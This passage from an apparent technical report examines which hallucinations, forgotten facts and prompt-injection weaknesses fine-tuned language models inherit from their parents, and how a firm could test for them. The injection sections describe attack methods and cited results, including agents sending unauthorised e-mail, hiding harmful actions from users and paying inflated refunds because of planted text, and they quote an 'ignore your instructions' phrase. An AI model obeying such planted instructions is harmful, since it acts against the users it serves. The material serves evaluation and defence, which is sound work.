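These figures probably don't resemble those of an ordinary derivative, because the adapter was meant to reduce hallucination. About 86% of the Chinese hallucinations were loops in which the model repeated a phrase, rather than plausible falsehoods. With a stricter cut-off of 0.4, the count for Chinese fell from 17,994 to 3,967, a reduction of 78% instead of 96%, which suggests that some of the repaired translations were still poor. A different detector, which looks for repeated phrases, also found a drop, from 2.53% of Chinese translations to 0.11%, so the improvement wasn't just an artefact of the detector used to build the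 training data.

Another comparison by Tang and colleagues is more relevant to the appliance firm. They changed the training objective but kept the same parent and example pairs. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the better translations reduced hallucinations in Chinese from 2,178 to 931, but raised them in German from 47 to 124 and also raised them in Czech and Icelandic. Training the model only to widen the gap between the better translation and the hallucinated one raised hallucinations in Russian from 186 to 83,836, almost 18% of the sentences. Combining the two objectives left two hallucinations in Russian and one in German. No one could have predicted these results from the parent's record or by inspecting the training examples.

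### Overlap between models from the same maker

Comparisons of published models often use *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of failures that two models share divided by the number that either of them has:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap between two models' failures is 0 if they never fail on the same item and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. It can be low even when there is a good deal of inheritance. For ALMA and its derivative in Chinese, the two sets of failures are strongly linked, but the overlap is only 34 / (2,192 + 80 − 34), or about 0.015, because one set is much smaller than the other.

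Two models can have a high overlap in failures even if neither inherited any from the other. If two unrelated models each fail a share *p* of the items, and do so independently, their expected overlap (the items both fail divided by the items at least one fails) is roughly *p* / (2 − *p*). This is 0.05 when each fails 10% of the items but 0.67 when each fails 80%, so any set of very hard questions will make unrelated models look related.

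Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic and had people label the answers. They started with 1,500 questions, many about common false beliefs, rare facts and matters nobody can answer. After removing unclear questions, they tried the rest on several models, kept those most likely to cause hallucinations, and then added further questions they had not tried on any model. This is a sensible way to make a test hard, but it favours questions on which many models fail, which raises the overlap between any two models' hallucinations.

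Two models from one maker may also agree because they share training text. To argue for inheritance, a researcher would need to show that a parent shares more failures with its derivative than with an unrelated model of similar ability. Even a large overlap between two separately trained models from the same company can't provide this evidence.

The result also depends on what counts as the same failure. Someone studying invented software package names might count a match only when two models make up the same name. This is much stricter than counting every request on which both models fail. Of ALMA's 34 shared failures, for example, only three were identical translations. Overlaps from studies that use different criteria can't be compared.

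### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on facts it had not known began to give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning, so they measure only new failures.

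The researchers first tested which facts the model could already recall. The questions covered simple relations, such as the capital of a country or the language of a book. They asked the model each question 20 times, with a different selection of worked examples in the prompt each time. They classed a fact as highly known if the model was right every time, and as unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and set aside other highly known facts to test whether the model could still recall them after training.

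In the first one or two passes through the examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format of the task, and its accuracy on held-out facts reached 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 percentage points. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of training, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself had not caused the loss.

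Larger models lost somewhat less accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning and at 95–97% after training on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had known only some of the time, with Llama dropping from about 63% to 45%.

Leaving unknown facts out of the training data did not protect all of the model's existing knowledge. The researchers also tracked a small group of *weakly known* facts. In the original trials, the model never gave the correct answer to these as its first choice, but sometimes did when it sampled alternatives. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially got about 15–17% of them right. After training only on highly known facts, it got 4–5%, worse than after training on the full mixture. Training on highly known facts may have made the weakly known ones harder to retrieve.

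The firm's support tickets contain many facts unknown to the base model, such as the part number of a pump for last year's dishwasher, which it could not have learned in pretraining. Training on thousands of such tickets may teach the model some of the part numbers while making it lose some of what it had already learned about dishwashers.

### Why the old facts suffer

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question in the training set, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. They trace this idea to a 2023 talk by John Schulman and to later work by Zhang and colleagues (2025). The second is that the model has limited capacity and new facts displace old ones, which would follow from work on storage capacity by Allen-Zhu and Li (2025). They favour the third, interference, in which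 learning new facts changes the parts of the network that also represent similar old facts. They cite Nishi and colleagues (2025), among others, for this effect.

To separate these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena). Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The training was otherwise identical, and the number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million. The model learned all of them in every case.

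Accuracy on real locations fell 39 percentage points from its peak with a million name-like places, but only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, regardless of how many there were. If the cause were a general habit of answering, both should have done similar harm, because the model had as many unknown facts to learn in each case. If the cause were limited storage capacity, a million random identifiers should also have led to a large drop, because the model has to store those too.

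The researchers next made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of a random identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 places with each kind of name.

| Invented places | Average similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real locations (percentage points) |
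|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Names made from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more an invented place resembled real cities, the more the model forgot about real ones. Its internal representations of the real locations also shifted by about 5% early in training, as it learned the task, whether the invented places had random identifiers or name-like ones. The shift stopped there with random identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like ones.

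Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the network represents each place *x* by a list of numbers *k*ₓ, its *key*, and each possible answer *y* by another list, *u*ᵧ. A single matrix *W* stores the facts by adding up the products of answers and keys. The score of answer *y* for place *x* is then *u*ᵧᵀ*Wk*ₓ, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Training it on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes *W*, and the score of any answer *y* for Milan changes by

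η · ⟨*u*ᵧ, *u*(Greece) − *ū*⟩ · ⟨*k*(Bergadena), *k*(Milan)⟩

where η is the size of the training step, *ū* is the average of the answers weighted by the network's current predictions, and the angle brackets multiply two lists number by number and add up the results. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, learning about Bergadena has no effect on Milan. If it is large, Milan gets a push towards Greece almost as strong as the one that Bergadena received.

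A single push will seldom matter, because the score for Italy starts some way ahead of the runner-up. Kaplan and colleagues call this lead the margin, *m*. After *M* new facts, the accumulated overlap is *S* = *M* × (average squared overlap), and the chance of forgetting Milan rises as

*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*))

gets smaller, where *d* is the length of the keys. Four times as many new facts of the same kind would double the typical disturbance. A fact with a small margin needs less disturbance to tip it over, which fits the finding that the models lost more of the facts they had known only some of the time.

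The formula can predict which new facts will do more damage, but not how much. Even the ranking depends on measuring overlap in the right way. With the average similarities from the table, the accumulated overlap is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should then have done far more harm, but they did less, probably because all of a model's representations have something in common that raises every similarity without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use the similarities only to rank sets of equal size, where the prediction was correct.

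The experiment's definition of hallucination also limits what the results can rule out, because it covers only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. A habit of guessing would do the most harm on questions that the model could never answer, where the right response is "I don't know." The firm's model could forget how an older washing machine works after learning about a similar new one, and could also learn from years of confident support replies to invent an answer about a machine that none of the tickets mentioned.

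If interference is the main cause of forgetting, the firm should expect new failures to cluster around the subjects of its training data. Training on order numbers that resemble nothing else should do little harm. Training on a new product whose name and functions are close to those of a well-known one would be riskier, so the test questions should cover the well-known product even if no ticket mentions it.

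### Ordinary training data and other kinds of derivative

Because real training data seldom consists of lists of facts, Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. The parent got 82.0% of the factual test questions right. The best accuracy at any point in their training runs was 86.9%, but the model given ordinary fine-tuning finished at 79.5%. It finished 7.4 points below that peak but only 2.6 below its parent, so comparing just the finished model with its parent would miss most of the loss. Training had apparently improved how the model answered but eroded some of its knowledge, and the two effects partly cancelled out.

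The firm can't assume that training only an adapter protects its base model's knowledge. In the experiment with known and unknown facts, Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA with adapters of several sizes, along with other methods that restrict changes to the weights. Accuracy on the held-out facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning. Leaving out unknown facts, freezing parts of the network or training the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs (*self-distillation*) worked much better.

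These experiments all concern further training. For quantisation, merging and distillation from another model, the interference account provides only predictions, each of which the firm would have to test.

Quantisation rounds the weights without regard to particular facts. It should mostly affect answers with small margins, which the model gave correctly only some of the time before rounding. The firm can test this by asking each question several times before quantising the model, then checking whether the new failures fall mostly among the questions it answered inconsistently.

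Merging combines the changes from several fine-tuned models in the same weights, so the disturbances that each has caused to an old fact can add up. Merging two models trained on different brands of washing machine might therefore damage more shared knowledge than merging one of them with a model trained on tax law. The disturbances could also partly cancel out if they push in opposite directions.

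In distillation, the student trains on the teacher's hallucinated answers along with its correct ones. If the student hasn't already learned the true answer, it may learn a hallucinated one as readily as a correct one, and doing so could disrupt what it had learned about similar subjects. The student could then pick up both the teacher's mistakes and new mistakes that neither model had made before.

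## Which prompt-injection weaknesses a derivative inherits and which fine-tuning adds

The appliance firm's support model has to read customers' e-mails without following instructions from strangers who write to the same address. Its resistance to these injected instructions comes mostly from the base model's original training. Fine-tuning on support tickets could weaken that resistance or leave it unchanged, and one unusual kind of fine-tuning can produce a model that is fairly hard to hijack. Researchers have measured injection on many separately trained models and have measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals of harmful requests, but they have seldom measured how it affects injection. As a result, much of the evidence that derivatives inherit injection weaknesses is indirect.

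### Why a weakness can survive fine-tuning

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that a model-specific *chat template* supplies the markers separating the system prompt, the user's request and the output of each tool, such as e-mail or a database. A derivative usually keeps its parent's template, and with it the parent's way of treating instructions in a tool's output.

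The firm could accidentally disturb this part of the inheritance. If it trains its adapter on tickets laid out as plain questions and answers, thousands of training examples will have no marker for untrusted text. Sometimes no suitable template exists. Hofer and colleagues could not run one kind of attack on Gemma3-4B because they found no template for the model that supported tool calls in the available software. A firm that had to write its own template would have little reason to rely on the parent's test results. *TRACER* (2026) notes that researchers usually train and test a defence with only one format for outside text, and rarely check whether the resistance carries over to another.

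A derivative also keeps most of its parent's internal representations. Choi and colleagues found that the attention heads that track supplied text behave much the same before and after fine-tuning. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) showed that probes of a model's internal activity could tell instructions from data, even when the content and format changed. But a model can represent this difference without acting on it. In controlled tests on Qwen models, the probes could read whether text was instruction or data at an earlier point in the computation than the point where editing that signal strongly affected which tool the model chose.

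They also compared runs in which an injection hijacked the agent with runs in which the agent resisted, and used the difference to edit the model's internal activity. Edits applied to the injected text or just before the agent acted reduced attack success, but edits at random positions had little effect. Edits that worked for one channel of outside text worked poorly for others. Yu and colleagues did not compare parents with derivatives, but their results suggest that fine-tuning could change how a model acts on its understanding of roles without changing that understanding.

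Some direct evidence from derivatives comes from fingerprints made of injected prompts. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 463 further-trained and 230 quantised models and recognised a high proportion of the derivatives of five base models. However, a match does not show that an attacker could exploit the derivative.

### Transfer between models of one family

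Hofer and colleagues measured whether injections that work on one model also work on others. They used AgentDojo, a test in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading text that contains an attacker's instructions. A program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an unauthorised e-mail. They used an automated search to tune injections to Qwen3-4B, some for one particular user task and others to work whatever the user had asked. They then ran both kinds, unchanged, on seven other models.

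| Model receiving the injection | Success when tuned to one task | Success when tuned to any task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The 61.3% figure overstates how vulnerable Qwen3-4B is to this method, because the researchers chose cases in which an injection had already worked on it. The single-task injections succeeded 23.0% of the time over the full set of 80 task combinations. Choosing successful cases makes sense in a study of transfer, but it means the other models' figures are not their ordinary attack success rates either.

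The injections designed to work on any task kept about three-quarters of their success when they were moved to Qwen3-32B, while those designed for one task kept only about two-fifths. An attacker who has a public model but doesn't know a related model's exact task may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than one would expect.

The larger Qwen models are related to Qwen3-4B but aren't fine-tuned from it, because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights. A derivative starts from its parent's weights, which gives some reason to expect more transfer, but these figures don't measure it. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks discovered on a parent work better on its fine-tuned derivatives than jailbreaks discovered on unrelated models do.

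Hofer and colleagues conclude that the injections are largely specific to a model family. But every model they tested from outside the family was commercial, and at least one of these resists injection well in general, which could also explain the result. When they attacked GPT-5 directly with a more effective search, they succeeded only 4.5% of the time, compared with 44.6% on Qwen3-4B. Injections transferred from Qwen3-4B would probably have done badly on GPT-5 even if the two models had been related. A better control would be an unrelated open model about as easy to hijack as Qwen3-32B. If the same injections succeeded on a quarter of attempts there too, the shared family would explain very little.

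### The public competition of 2026

Hand-written injections can transfer more easily between model families. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

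These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed on a working system. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause, which few real attackers would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Even so, successes on every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as shop and e-mail systems, as the firm's does, than against coding agents (4.8% versus 2.5%).

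More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rate and score on a test of difficult science questions was −0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues infer that a model's family and training method matter more than its capability. With only 13 models, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability, and within the Claude family the more capable models were more resistant. Still, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found a similarly weak correlation of −0.28 among 19 models, some of them small open ones, with attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%.

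Among weak models, less capable ones may be harder to hijack. Hofer and colleagues found Gemma3-4B harder to hijack than Qwen3-4B, but it was also worse at ordinary tasks, and they suspect that it sometimes failed to carry out the attacker's instructions because it was less capable. A derivative could likewise seem more resistant only because fine-tuning had made it worse at using its tools.

"Family" in these comparisons means models from one maker, which need not share any weights. Models from the same maker can also differ widely in how vulnerable they are. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. A firm that moves to its supplier's newer base model could see as large a change in either direction. The competition included one openly declared derivative, Meta's SecAlign-70B, fine-tuned to resist injection.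 Its parent was not among the 13 models, so the results can't show what the derivative kept or lost.

The reruns also showed that attacks transferred more readily from robust models to vulnerable ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks in the selection that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, succeeded 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

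Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits something basic about how models follow instructions. It may also be that some attacks are simply stronger than others, so those that beat the most resistant model beat most of the rest. Participants were also able to adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the apparent transfer. Neither of these last two explanations requires the models to be related.

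As with hallucination, the firm can't conclude that a shared failure is inherited until it has tried the same attack on unrelated models, because some attacks work on nearly every model. In one group of 63 almost identical attacks, the same template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Such broad attacks also limit what a supplier gains by hiding which base model it used, since an attacker can succeed without knowing the base model.

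### How ordinary fine-tuning can weaken resistance

Training can greatly change how a model treats instructions in data without much effect on its other abilities. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes training GPT-5-Mini to prioritize the more authoritative of two conflicting instructions, after which it also resisted injections better. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), defensive fine-tuning of Qwen3.6-27B cut successful injections in AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 90.0% to 89.7%. Fine-tuning could presumably also weaken a model's resistance to injections without much effect on its general abilities, and a firm that tested only those abilities would miss the change.

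The firm's support tickets could cause such a deterioration even though nobody wrote them with bad intentions. In a typical ticket, a customer asks for a copy of an invoice or a new delivery date, and the employee complies. Training an adapter on thousands of these could teach the model to carry out requests it finds in e-mails. The tickets probably contain few examples, if any, of an employee answering the genuine question in a message and ignoring an instruction planted beside it, so the model would get little or no practice at doing that.

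This mechanism is plausible, but experiments have hardly tested it. One relevant measure is the separation score, explained in *ASIDE* (2025). The tester puts an instruction unrelated to the task in the part of the input meant for instructions, and then in the part meant for data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports an attempt to raise three models' scores by fine-tuning, which barely changed them. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.53% on average, and training on preferences between answers raised it by 1.96%. The experiment did not use ordinary task data, so it can't show how much harm fine-tuning on a set of support tickets would do.

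A parent must also have some resistance before a derivative can lose it. In the tests for *Meta-SecAlign*, 97.3% of injections succeeded against Qwen3-4B without defensive training in a test built on the same separation data, but only 3.4% did in AgentDojo. Fine-tuning could hardly raise the first rate, but it could raise the second a lot. The AgentDojo rate also depends heavily on the attacks, since Hofer and colleagues reached 44.6% on Qwen3-4B with better ones on a selection of the tasks. To detect a loss of resistance, the firm would need to test the parent and the derivative with the same attacks, including some that sometimes succeed against the parent.

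There is much more evidence on whether fine-tuned models still refuse harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports training LoRA adapters for three models on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. One pass through the data made the models' answers to dangerous requests substantially more harmful, without any jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness reached 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.20–0.22 for two larger Qwen2.5 models. Harmless training data and a small adapter were therefore enough to weaken the models' trained refusals. Their training to ignore instructions in data could be more or less fragile.

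The size of such effects is hard to estimate. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), safety results varied a surprising amount even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. If injection test results vary in the same way, the firm could train two adapters on the same tickets and find that only one had weakened the model's resistance to injection.

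The training method may also affect injection risk. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on science questions disrupted more of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's existing circuits than reinforcement learning did, although it taught the new task faster. The firm trains on its employees' past replies, which is supervised fine-tuning, so it may be using the riskier method. But the experiment measured the loss of earlier abilities and did not test prompt injection.

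### Where the figure of 22 times comes from

The most often repeated claim about fine-tuning and security is that fine-tuning makes a model 22 times more likely to produce harmful output. It comes from Robust Intelligence's press release of 28 May 2024, *Fine-Tuning Breaks Model Alignment and Introduces New Vulnerabilities*. Cisco, which bought Robust Intelligence later that year, describes the experiment behind the number in *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*.

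Researchers compared Llama-2-7B with three models that Microsoft researchers had derived from it for biomedicine, finance and law. They gave each model 250 jailbreak prompts and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 4. Four of Llama-2-7B's answers (1.6%) scored above 1, compared with 66, 67 and 69 of the derivatives' answers (26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6%).

A derivative's share of harmful answers was therefore about 17 times its parent's. The figure of 22 is a ratio of *odds*, in which one divides the harmful answers by the harmless ones before comparing:

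(0.264 / 0.736) / (0.016 / 0.984) ≈ 22

Cisco's post correctly reports "22 times greater odds" in its results, but its introduction and the press release say "22 times more likely". The derivatives' share of harmful answers was about 17 times Llama-2-7B's. The difference between 17 and 22 matters less than the small count behind both, since Llama-2-7B gave only four harmful answers. If it had given eight, the derivatives' share would have been only about eight times as large. Cisco's claim that the derivatives were three times more susceptible to jailbreaks compares average compliance scores, which were 0.54 for Llama-2-7B and 1.66–1.73 for the derivatives.

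Cisco's fine-tuning research did not test prompt injection. Every prompt came from a user trying to get a forbidden answer, and the models had no documents to read or tools to misuse. The confusion with prompt injection arose as others passed the finding on. Cisco included the research in its 2025 *State of AI Security* report, which the law firm MoFo then cited in a note to clients as evidence that fine-tuned models are more vulnerable to "prompt injection attacks". MoFo defines these in a footnote as the use of prompts to alter a model's behaviour or outputs, which is broad enough to cover any jailbreak. The note leaves out Cisco's 22-times figure, but Cisco's product e-book includes it, and a reader who saw both could easily conclude that fine-tuning makes injection 22 times more likely to succeed.

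The experiment does support the narrower claim that all three derivatives lost much of their parent's restraint after training on specialist texts unrelated to jailbreaks. Cisco suggests that safety training steers a model away from harmful answers without removing its ability to give them, so later changes to the weights can undo the steering. The same could be true of a model's tendency to ignore instructions in data. But the size of the effect has no bearing on the appliance firm's case, because the three derivatives had extensive further training on medical abstracts, financial news and similar texts, and their parent dates from 2023.

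### Fine-tuning an untuned base model for one task

Fine-tuning can also produce a model that rarely obeys injections, if it starts from a base model that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. JATMO, a method Piet and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains such a model on instruction-free examples of one task, for instance reviews followed by their summary. A model trained this way to summarise should treat everything it receives as material to summarise.

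In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) tested this with more systematic attacks than earlier studies had used. They had GPT-3.5 summarize each of 1,500 groups of three beauty-product reviews. They used this data to train LoRA adapters for three untuned base models and to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions. They tested each model with 72 injections meant to make it add a certain word to its summary and 72 meant to make it give the current date.

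| Model after fine-tuning | Similarity to the reference summaries (0 to 1) | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100% |

The untuned models were much harder to hijack, but some attacks still succeeded. Suri and McCrae attribute these to pretraining, because web text is full of tutorials and other writing that gives an instruction and then shows someone carrying it out. A model can learn some tendency to follow instructions before anyone trains it as an assistant, and its derivatives also inherit that tendency.

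The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo can't show how much of the benefit came from JATMO, because GPT-3.5 Turbo differs in more than its earlier instruction training. It is a different and much larger model. A fairer test would fine-tune two versions of Llama 2 on the same reviews, one with earlier instruction training and one without. Suri and McCrae also observe that the models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. The weaker models may have resisted partly because they did most tasks poorly, including the injected ones. The summary scores exaggerate this pattern because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, which gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an advantage in matching them.

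GPT-3.5 Turbo's result is the most relevant to the appliance firm. Like the firm's support model, it was trained to follow instructions before it was fine-tuned for a narrow task, and every injection still worked afterwards. Fine-tuning on a single task does not by itself stop a model from following injected instructions. The firm could start again from a base model without instruction tuning, but a model that can do only one task could not read a message, look up an order and decide how to reply. JATMO would suit a smaller task that needs no tools, such as summarising each e-mail for an employee.

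## Testing a derivative against its parent

The appliance firm can't predict its model's mistakes from its support tickets or the base model's published scores, so it has to run the same tests on the model and its parent. It first fixes the test items, chat template, sampling settings and grading method to be sure that any difference comes from the weights. It then tests the parent, the derivative and an unrelated model of similar ability, and compares the results item by item.

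### Choosing the items

A hallucination test should resemble the work the derivative does. Alansari and Luqman compare HalluScore, their Arabic test, with ten others. HaluEval and HotpotQA supply a text to answer from, while TruthfulQA and FreshQA test what a model can say without one. MedHallu covers only medicine. The firm's model answers from product manuals, so HaluEval is closer to its task than TruthfulQA. Neither test covers dishwashers, so the firm would have to write most of its questions itself and keep them out of the training data.

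Some of these questions should have no answer in the manuals, because otherwise the firm couldn't find out whether fine-tuning had taught its model to guess. TruthfulQA, FreshQA and HalluScore contain unanswerable questions, but HaluEval and MedHallu don't.

For prompt injection, researchers still use AgentDojo. AgentDyn, from 2026, adds tasks in which the agent has to follow harmless instructions in outside text, so a model can't do well by ignoring everything it reads. For web-browsing agents, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites.

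The test closest to the firm's work is in *Beyond Instruction Override*, by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026). In one of its 90 cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund from the order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer has planted text to raise the refund to $1,074.99. In some versions of the attack, the planted text is a direct instruction to pay the larger sum; in others, it is a false claim, for example that policy requires adding a $175 repair cost. Across five models with no defence, false claims about the rules succeeded 21.2% of the time and direct instructions 15.0%. A defence that strips out suspected injections cut the success rate of direct instructions to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A firm that tested only "ignore your instructions" messages would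 overestimate its safety.

The firm also has to test whether the model follows an injection, rather than whether it can recognise one. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify pages and, in a separate test, to carry out a task with the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when classifying it.

Each injection item also needs a clean version, to check that the derivative hasn't merely become worse at using its tools. The most informative failures are those that *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls robustness negative flips. For the firm, these are items where the derivative still does the clean task correctly but fails against an attack that its parent resisted.

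### Keeping everything else the same

The firm should save the exact text that each model receives, including the template's markers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared published test results for models and their quantised versions, and accepted an item only if a hash of the full prompt matched in both runs. Some pairs of runs had no items in common, so the published difference in scores compared answers to different prompts. The firm therefore has to run the parent itself instead of relying on a published score.

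If the firm trained its adapter with a different template from the parent's, it should run the parent with both templates. Otherwise it can't distinguish the effect of the new weights from that of the new template.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. This removes most of the random variation between runs but hides mistakes that customers would occasionally see. If the deployed system uses a higher temperature, the test should use it too and collect several answers to each item.

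*Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which collected ten answers per item from successive versions of Llama and Qwen. Most items showed no reliable change (78.7% from Llama 3 to 3.1, and 72.0% from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3). The reliable changes were usually large, with a median of five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. These models are new versions from the same makers, not derivatives, but the method would work equally well for the firm's derivatives.

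An easier check is to run the parent twice. If 40 of 1,000 grades differ between the two runs, about 40 of the differences between parent and derivative may also be noise.

### Counting inherited and new failures

Suppose the firm runs 1,000 items. The parent fails 200 and the derivative fails 230, with 150 failures in common.

| | Derivative passes | Derivative fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent passes** | 720 | 80 |
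| **Parent fails** | 50 | 150 |

The firm can calculate two rates from these counts:

carry-over rate = items both fail / items the parent fails = 150 / 200 = 75%

new-failure rate = items only the derivative fails / items the parent passes = 80 / 800 = 10%

Fine-tuning also repaired 50 items. Together, the two rates give the derivative's total of 23% (75% of the parent's 20% plus 10% of the remaining 80%). Comparing such figures across papers requires checking the denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a "negative flip rate", which divides the same new failures by all the items. Here it would be 8%.

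The derivative's overall failure rate is only three points higher than its parent's. If the firm treated the results as two separate samples of 1,000, the p-value would be about 0.10 and it might dismiss the difference as luck. But both models answered the same items, and the 870 on which they agreed can't show which model is worse. *McNemar's test* uses only the 130 items on which they differed. If fine-tuning had made the model neither better nor worse overall, a changed item would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure. With *b* new failures and *c* repairs, the test statistic is

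(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (80 − 50)² / 130 ≈ 6.9

This gives a p-value of about 0.009, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

When few items have changed, an exact version of the test is more reliable. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish model with Llama 3.1 8B. The test treats each changed item as a coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a split of 80 against 50, the p-value is about 0.011. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version for testers who only want to know whether a modified model has deteriorated. This version would halve the p-value here, but the firm would have to choose it before seeing the results.

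A p-value doesn't show how large the change is. For comparisons before and after fine-tuning, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error of the difference as

√((*b* + *c*) − (*c* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of items. In the example this is 1.14 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. The firm can be fairly confident that its model has become worse, but not whether the loss is trivial or serious.

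The overall rate can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and its quantised version on a particular test. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of items whose grade changed was 12%. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but differed on individual items in 128 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024), which studied updates to language models, found more new failures when the overall improvement was smaller. A supplier may therefore truthfully report "no change in accuracy" even though the model it sold the firm gets different questions wrong.

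*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the firm can save effort by retesting only the questions that the parent found hard. In six updates across four model families, the old model's difficulty or lack of confidence didn't fully explain which items only the new model failed, and the link was weaker on harder tasks. A derivative usually differs less from its parent than one version does from the next, so its new failures might be easier to predict, but the firm should test a broad set of items at least once before assuming so.

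### Adding an unrelated model

To estimate how many of the 150 shared failures come from hard items, the firm runs a control model of similar size and overall failure rate that another company trained separately. A much weaker control would fail on nearly everything and make lineage seem irrelevant.

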